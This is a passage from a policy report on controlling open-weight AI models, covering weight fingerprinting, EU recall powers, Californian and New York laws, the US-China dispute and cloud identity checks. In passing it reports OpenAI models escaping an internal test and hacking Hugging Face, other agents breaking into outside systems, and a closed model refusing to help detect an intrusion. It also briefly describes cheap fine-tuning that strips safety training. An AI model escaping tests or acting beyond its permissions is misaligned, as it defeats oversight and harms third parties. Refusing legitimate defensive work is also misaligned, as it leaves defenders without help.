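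*SELF* (2025) presents a fingerprint calculated from the weights, which still identified a Llama 2 model after heavy fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues acted as a dishonest company hosting someone else's model. They completely bypassed ten earlier fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. The results differ partly because a host can interfere with what outsiders see, whereas the SELF team had direct access to the weights. That team also tested its own method, so the method may look weaker once others attack it.

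If police seized an attacker's server, they could use a fingerprint in the weights to identify the model on it, even if the attacker had modified the model. They couldn't use the fingerprint to find out which model had written the scripts for Siemens PLCs, because a script doesn't contain any weights. Marking the model's output doesn't solve this problem either. Casper and colleagues note that people running the model can switch off some of these marks and that common modifications to the model can erase others.

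Fingerprints may be most useful to platforms. Comparing weights could have exposed the disguised models that people uploaded to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models on such a platform are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods. But comparing two models takes little compute, so a platform could more easily check new uploads against a short list of withdrawn models. That would help it remove disguised copies from its own site, but would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

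## Recall and shutdown in European and Californian law

The European Commission can order a company to recall an AI model, even one whose weights anyone can download. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it. Both measures put the duty on the developer, who can do little about copies on other people's machines.

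### What open-source models escape

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops a broadly capable model and puts it on the European market under their own name, whether free or paid. These duties apply whatever the provider's home country (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source providers based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

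To qualify, the provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and it can't charge for the model. The non-commercial licence that Meta gave researchers for the first LLaMA would not have qualified.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that its abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, since outsiders can study published weights, which makes some of the paperwork less necessary. This transparency doesn't stop anyone from using a model to attack a waterworks.

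The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which could matter if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

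Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident to include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Few of the known attacks on utilities would meet that criterion, even if they had happened in the EU and an AI agent had run them. Staff at Bremanger closed the valve after four hours, and the British power plant was down for four days. An incident also qualifies if it causes death, serious injury, or serious harm to property or the environment. But a provider of open-weight models may learn of an incident only from the news.

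### The recall power

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these last three measures as the most extreme.

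The Act defines withdrawal as any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies after deployers (people or organisations that use the system professionally) have received it, and covers any measure meant to have it returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. These definitions are close to the ordinary meanings of the two words, but they have two weaknesses when applied to published weights.

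The EU AI Act's definitions of recall cover AI systems, while Article 93 applies to models. A chatbot is a system, and the weights inside it belong to a model. The Act doesn't separately define recalling a model, even in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page. A court would probably adapt the existing definitions, but a provider could dispute how far they apply to a file on a stranger's computer.

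Because of the word "aiming", a provider could also argue that it had carried out a recall once it had made a genuine effort to have the copies disabled, even if thousands were still running. That reading would be fair to the provider, since it is unreasonable to fine a company for failing to do something impossible. But a provider could then obey a recall order while the model remained available to attackers.

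A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million, which could still be ruinous. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that providers can also be fined for giving false or incomplete information or refusing access to a model.

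### What changed in 2026

The duties of model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers Qwen2.5-Coder, the 2024 model that the LameHug malware used.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not change the power to recall models or the fines for model providers.

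The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained new powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties. These powers suit a hosted chatbot but don't cover a system that someone else builds on downloaded weights. National authorities generally remain responsible for those systems.

The amendments also banned certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the explanatory text, what a provider can reasonably do about misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source. The text separately mentions providers that keep "effective control" through a website or platform. European lawmakers therefore recognised the difference between hosted and downloaded systems but did not apply it to the recall of models.

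### How the Commission has used its powers

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one. Asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

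In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, possibly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and testing before release.

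As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an order to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### A recall order against a foreign developer

Suppose a company outside Europe trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and publishes the weights under the permissive Apache licence. Thousands of people download the model. Months later, attackers use it against a European waterworks, and the Commission decides the model is too dangerous to leave on the market.

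Officials might find an open-weight model easier to investigate than a hosted one, because they could download the weights and test them without the company's help. They could then discuss remedies with the company. If the company offered to reduce the risk, the Commission could make its promises binding and close the case. Otherwise the Commission could order a recall.

To comply with the order, the provider would have to take the weights off its own pages, or at least block downloads from the EU, and stop offering the model as an online service there. It would also have to try to get existing copies deleted, presumably by asking repositories, hosting companies and known users. Because the order concerns the European market, the provider could probably leave the weights online for everyone else, and Europeans could then download them through a foreign server. A company with European customers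 would have good reason to obey, but one with no staff, assets or sales in Europe might not, and the Commission could find it hard to collect a fine.

**Repositories** such as Hugging Face are not the model's provider if they only store someone else's weights, so an order under Article 93 would not bind them directly. The Act also places duties on distributors, but it defines them as those who supply an AI system, which excludes bare weights. A large platform would probably cooperate with the Commission anyway. The Apache licence would rule out a copyright claim like the one Meta made over LLaMA.

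European businesses would probably stop using the model if its provider or a regulator asked them to, but Article 93 does not require a utility to delete a copy from its own computers. National authorities supervise most businesses that use AI systems and could act against a particular dangerous system, but they would have to do so business by business and would need to know who was running the model.

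People who use the model as a hobby are not deployers under the Act, so an order would not require them to do anything, and the provider probably wouldn't know who they were. Attackers who ignore the model's licence would probably ignore a recall too.

The order could therefore get the model withdrawn within Europe and make hosted access harder to find, but no one could enforce it against unknown holders. It would also come too late for the attack that prompted it. A European order against a hosted model could work within hours, as the American one did with Fable 5.

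### Who is responsible for a modified copy

The attackers in this example might use a version whose safeguards a third party had removed. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

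Removing safeguards takes nowhere near that much. The longest fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered training data took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. If each GPU performed 10^15 operations per second, that comes to

2 × 17 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations,

or about 27,000 times less than the threshold. That attack was on a small model, but one that took a hundred times as much computing power would still use less than 1% of the threshold.

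Under the guidelines, the person who removed the safeguards would therefore have none of a model provider's duties, although they might be liable under other laws. Even someone who crossed the threshold would mainly have to document the changes. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

The rule makes sense for ordinary users, because a utility that adapts a model to its own pumps shouldn't have to do the same paperwork as a company that trained one from scratch. But the rule leaves most of the responsibility with the original provider, so that provider's risk assessment should cover modified versions too.

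### California's shutdown bill

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An AI-run attack on a dam would have qualified if it was destructive enough.

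Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. This meant stopping the training and switching off every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. The California Legislature's bill text likewise required incident reports to cover a modified version only if it was "controlled by the developer". Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is sensible if utilities come to depend on a hosted model.

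Opponents of the bill called this a kill switch. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared someone could delete them. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already amended it to make clear that the duty applied only to models still in the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among the points opponents had misrepresented.

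Brookings was right about the text. A developer of an open-weight model could have met the duty by switching off its own servers, and everyone who had downloaded the model would have kept it. But the duty would then have done nothing about the copies most likely to worry a utility after an attack. For hosted models, it would mostly have put into law what companies could already do.

Open-model developers had a better argument about liability. Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million worth of computing power did not count as a developer, so the original developer could still have been responsible for harm done with the altered version. Meta and others argued that this would discourage them from releasing weights, since they could not supervise how strangers used them.

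Supporters replied that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. The developer's model also had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it, so a court would probably have asked whether the attacker could have done the same without it. This would have protected developers whose models added little to what was already available. A company about to publish the strongest model yet would have had less protection, and might have decided not to release it. That possible deterrent was the part of the bill most likely to have changed what attackers could download.

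Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed a ban in the legislature's version on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

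| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
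| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Neither law requires a developer to be able to shut down a model, or lets authorities order a recall. Both cover open-weight releases if the developer is large enough. California's strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company could publish a strong model without having to meet them.

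SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. These risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An attack on a dam that caused this much harm could qualify if agents ran it alone, but might not if a person approved each major step, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

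## The American dispute over restricting open-weight models

The federal government has done no more than California or New York to control released models. In 2026, officials in Washington threatened several measures against Chinese developers of open-weight models, but by December they had adopted none that would stop the American public from downloading the weights. Much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions. The law also gives the government far less power over weights that are already public than over weights a company keeps private.

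### What set off the dispute

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Within days the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). An official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the copying charge and argued that developers in both countries use distillation (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

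Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face without any employee directing them.

The two events raised different worries. The complaint about distillation is about theft, so a penalty for it could fall on a harmless model made by copying and would miss a dangerous one that its developer had trained honestly. The complaint still suited the administration, which wanted to act against Chinese companies without opposing open weights. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that covert copying on an industrial scale was unacceptable.

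### What officials proposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that stole American technology in this way. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which anyone needs a licence to supply controlled American goods or technology.

Officials had already considered most of the available measures in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four: putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, issuing a security advisory against their models, using supply-chain rules against them, and making American companies that host the models liable for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that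 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The measures looked more likely after Kimi K3. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that it had listed none over distillation by mid-October. The action Zhou described consisted of bans on government purchases, support for American open-weight models, and technical defences. For example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. Such defences may make the next model harder to copy, but they don't affect weights already released.

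A listing might have achieved less than either side assumed, because the list restricts what people supply to a company, and a free download passes from the company to the user. Many businesses would probably still avoid the company's models out of caution, and Axios writes that a listing would effectively cut off American access to them.

#### Liability for hosting companies

The proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models, and the order would have worked much like a ban.

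Making hosts liable for misuse could have made some attacks harder. The LameHug malware depended on a Chinese model that Hugging Face ran for it, and liability would have given the host a strong reason to watch for such misuse. But attackers could have moved to a foreign host or run the weights themselves. A small utility without the computers to run a model would have had fewer choices, since it could hardly send sensitive data to a foreign host. A narrower rule might make hosts liable only if they ignored clear signs of misuse, which would encourage monitoring without requiring them to guarantee that no misuse ever occurs, which is impossible.

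#### What the administration adopted

In August the White House set up a voluntary programme in which the government reviews companies' closed models before release. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3, because it relies on developers' cooperation.

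| Measure | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List designations or sanctions for Chinese developers | Threatened in July; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Liability for US companies that host Chinese models | Dropped in 2025; possible again in August 2026, but not adopted |
| Security advisory and supply-chain rules | Dropped in 2025; possible again in August 2026, but not adopted |
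| House bill on distillation | Pending |
| Government review before release | Adopted in August for closed models, and voluntary |
| Limits on remote access to advanced chips | Adopted in November; they do not cover weights |

The House bill dates from an earlier round of accusations in April, which O'Brien covered for the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The Commerce Department's export control bureau issued the chip rule (BIS, 2026).

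The hands-off approach to open models predates this administration. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for signs of serious risk rather than restrict them immediately. In the chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA said that foreign militaries could benefit from American model weights, but that restrictions could have unpredictable effects on the global digital ecosystem. NTIA gave this advice two years before Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, so it is weak evidence of what the agency would recommend for today's models.

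### Why the law protects published weights

#### Export rules

American export rules do not cover most technology and software that is already "published", meaning anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Once a developer releases weights in this way, the Commerce Department cannot use the ordinary rules to require a licence to export them.

The department kept to this principle in January 2025, when it first imposed controls on model weights. The controls covered the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, and exempted all open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".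 The post calls the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. That is fair for open weights, since a developer could avoid the controls by publishing a model's weights. The administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, according to a research paper with almost the same title, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion for published technology and could narrow it, as it has for some encryption software. But a narrower exclusion would do little to restrict Kimi K3, which a Chinese company published from China. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In June 2026 the chokepoint was Anthropic, which still held the only authorised copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

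#### Sanctions

Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with a company such as Moonshot or paying for its online service, but they might not stop anyone from downloading its weights. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using the main sanctions law to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books and films. The Treasury Department applies this protection only to works that already exist.

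It is unsettled whether a file of weights counts as informational material. A company could argue that weights carry information much as a disc does, and the government could answer that they work more like a machine. In a similar dispute in 2020, two federal judges relied on the protection for informational material when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A ban on Chinese models would therefore probably be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress passed it than if a president imposed it through sanctions.

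#### Free speech

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. A year later another appeals court agreed that code is speech, but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government that wanted to restrict weights would probably rely on the second ruling.

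Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expression and have a claim to the strongest First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein's argument seems to fit attacks on utilities better, because someone who uses Kimi K3 to attack a waterworks isn't reading the weights for their ideas.

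A law against publishing weights could fail under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they would still treat restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing before a court has judged the publication. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building speech protections into any licensing system because the question is still open. These might include a short deadline for licensing decisions and quick review by a judge.

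The people who download weights may have rights too. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The argument is about model outputs, and a court might not extend it to the models themselves. If a court did, the government could not ban downloads of Moonshot's models just because the company is Chinese.

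#### Before and after publication

| Obstacle | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules' exclusion of published technology | Does not apply, so the government can require a licence to send weights abroad | Applies, and takes the weights outside the ordinary rules |
| Sanctions law's protection of informational materials | Weak for models still in development | May protect downloads of a sanctioned company's finished weights |
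| First Amendment | Strongest against a rule that developers need permission to publish | Can still protect people who share or download the weights |

The U.S. government is therefore best placed to restrict a model before publication, when the main obstacle is the First Amendment and there are no outside copies to track down. But this applies only to developers within its reach. The Chinese government is much better placed to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

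Rules for hosting companies avoid some of these problems because they regulate a service rather than publishing. They can apply after a model is released, and they cover foreign models on American servers.

### The case for open release

On 24 July, soon after reports that the administration might restrict Chinese models, technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to Perrigo, OpenAI and Google signed after it was first published, and Anthropic did not sign. Siemens, whose PLCs were the subject of the federal warning in August, also signed.

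The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signers therefore accept that weights can't be recalled, but think a ban is the wrong response.

The signers argue that open weights let a business choose a suitable model for each job, change suppliers and keep control of its data. Many would benefit commercially because they sell chips, hosting or products built on such models, but their customers benefit too. A waterworks that downloads a model can keep using it whatever happens to the supplier. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June made that advantage much easier to explain.

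David Sacks was also worried about competition, and accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. A source close to the administration told Axios that these developers or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. But publicly, OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. An expensive testing requirement could still hurt smaller rivals.

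The best evidence that open-weight models help defenders came from the attack on Hugging Face. The company said it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. Nvidia cited the episode on 27 July, when it and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders a model that refuses fewer requests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But approving tens of thousands of small water utilities would take a long time, and a defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval.

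Another argument is that restrictions would leave Americans knowing less about models that everyone else still used. The Open Source Initiative points out in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that American researchers and government evaluators can test any model whose weights are public. A law could exempt researchers and evaluators, though, so this is a reason to write restrictions carefully rather than to have none. It also cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with the results of Hossain and colleagues, who got every open-weight model they tested to comply with harmful requests.

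Finally, supporters expect people abroad to use Chinese models if they can't get American ones. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress and would send the world's governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest threat to the country's lead. These are good objections to a general American ban, but weaker ones to holding back a single dangerous model, since most users could choose another American model that had passed its tests.

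### The case for review before release

Few critics in this dispute wanted to ban open weights altogether. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a ban "a terrible idea" but objects to leaving open models out of the August programme. The article's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to exempt the newer model from review because its weights were published, since Meta could then no longer correct every copy if something went wrong.

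Amodei likewise wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, and to use the results to judge whether open ones pose a greater risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers widen access to a model as they show that it is safe.

Opponents of a review say it would be pointless because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after it passes. MacCarthy answers that users can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. They can, but the company hosting a closed model can still close the user's account. A better answer is for reviewers to remove the safeguards during the test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

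Deciding what should count as failing is harder. Bengio and colleagues describe one approach, which is to measure a model's marginal risk, or how much its release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The result depends on which models the new one is compared with. Kimi K3 was well behind the best hosted models in the British and American tests in July, so it added little risk compared with them. But it got further in the simulated corporate attack than the previous best open-weight model, so an attacker who couldn't get past a hosted model's safeguards gained a good deal from its release. A review of open-weight models should probably compare them with earlier open-weight models, because those are what such an attacker would otherwise use.

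A marginal-risk test also has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Every model in a series could pass while the total risk kept rising. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, though reviewers would have to change it if defences improved.

A review with the power to block a model's release would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and without that power it would only be advisory. Even a binding review couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing at home. MacCarthy and Just Security therefore suggest requiring models to pass the review before companies can offer them on the American market. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also favours testing and restricting Chinese models, and criticises Kimi K3's lack of guardrails. A company like Moonshot would have a commercial reason to cooperate, but someone who had already downloaded a model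 that failed would not. The review would mostly affect businesses and the companies that host models for them.

### Whether restrictions move the risk elsewhere

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against restrictions more generally in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, saying that if governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor them. This would harm poorer countries most. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the GPUs that AI models typically need, so many governments can't train a leading model and can realistically only adapt somebody else's.

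The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples concern people evading a ban on something that was still available elsewhere. They are good evidence of what would happen if the United States banned Kimi K3, because copies are already widespread. They are much weaker evidence about a model whose developer never publishes it, because users would have no copy to find. Some would move to a weaker model, which is better than attackers having the stronger one.

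Gomes also objects that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness, which is how easily people can retrain a model. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a hosted model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI controls that service and could tighten its restrictions for all users.

Gomes prefers instead to build controls into AI chips and combine them with safety tests, liability and international oversight. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would stay outside the system for years. During that time, governments would still have to decide what to do about new open-weight releases.

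### China's own limits

The argument that users would switch to Chinese models depends on China continuing to release them. That became less certain in October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

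The Chinese draft has the same gap as the American rules. It exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 should be outside it. Whether it covers new models is less clear. Companies must register when they license Chinese technology for use abroad, and an open licence permits use anywhere, but the ministry's notice doesn't specify whether publishing new weights counts as licensing. If it does, Beijing could review a model before release, while it can still keep the model from spreading.

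*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what the draft could mean for countries that want control over their own AI. CNAS thinks Beijing may be moving away from its longtime support for open models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes American restrictions, also acknowledges that the supply of free Chinese models could shrink considerably.

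Chinese developers have so far limited releases only a little, as when Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Moonshot, however, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If Beijing did restrict its strongest new models, an American rule against releasing dangerous weights would be more effective and do less harm to American developers, because attackers and users would have fewer equally strong models to switch to. MacCarthy hoped that the two governments would cooperate on such risks in talks due to begin in September. Without some agreement, each government can argue that restricting its own developers would only help the other's.

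## Cutting off the computers that copies run on

Even if the United States and China both stopped the release of dangerous weights, people would keep the copies they already have. But a copy needs a computer to run on, and governments can control computers more easily than files. They can make it harder for attackers to buy or rent the powerful machines that the largest models need, but can do much less about small models, which run on ordinary computers and keep improving.

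### What a copy needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the processors doing the work. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but users can round the weights to 4 bits and usually lose only a little quality. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a model with one trillion weights fills

10^12 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^11 bytes,

or 500 gigabytes. A common type of data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need seven of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

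| Number of weights | Size at 4 bits | Machine needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 10 GB | A good home computer with a 16 GB graphics card | gpt-oss-20b, which PromptLock used |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU | gpt-oss-120b |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight such GPUs | Moonshot's Kimi K2 |

Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, will probably need a machine at least as large. An attacker could fit a trillion weights into 250 gigabytes by rounding each to 2 bits, but this makes the model less reliable. They could also keep the weights in a workstation's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. That might be too slow for an attacker who has to act before operators notice, though a spy with weeks to spare might accept it.

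Renting a server is easier than buying one. If a data-centre GPU rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour, and renting it for four days, the length of the Taiwan operation, would cost about $2,300. A criminal gang can afford that, so controls on rented servers have to work by identifying or refusing customers rather than by raising prices.

The hardware an attacker needs will shrink as small models improve. Shrinking a 500-gigabyte model to fit a 16-gigabyte graphics card takes five halvings. If the size needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a home computer could run a model as capable as today's trillion-weight models in five years, or in two and a half if it halved every six months. A small model doesn't have to match Kimi K3 to be dangerous. The Toronto worm's model fitted on one data-centre GPU and was good enough to take control of most of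 a badly defended test network.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts to rent computing power. At the end of his first term, President Trump had directed the department by executive order to propose such checks. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished, and there is no sign that the department has completed it since.

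Members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department but would not require them to (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

The American government already demands more of some Chinese companies. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The rule requires the buyer to run "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

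An attacker could get round an American identity check by renting from a foreign company, which might cost no more. Attackers could also use forged documents or steal a real customer's account. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so a criminal could pay an American to open an account. These methods take some effort, and each gives investigators another person or payment to trace, so the checks would probably help more with finding attackers than with preventing attacks.

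The i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope and that companies couldn't tell what an adequate check would involve. It also said the proposal ignored how little some providers know about their customers, and asked the department to develop voluntary programmes against abuse first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) acknowledged the security aim but pointed out that companies in every industry rely on these services.

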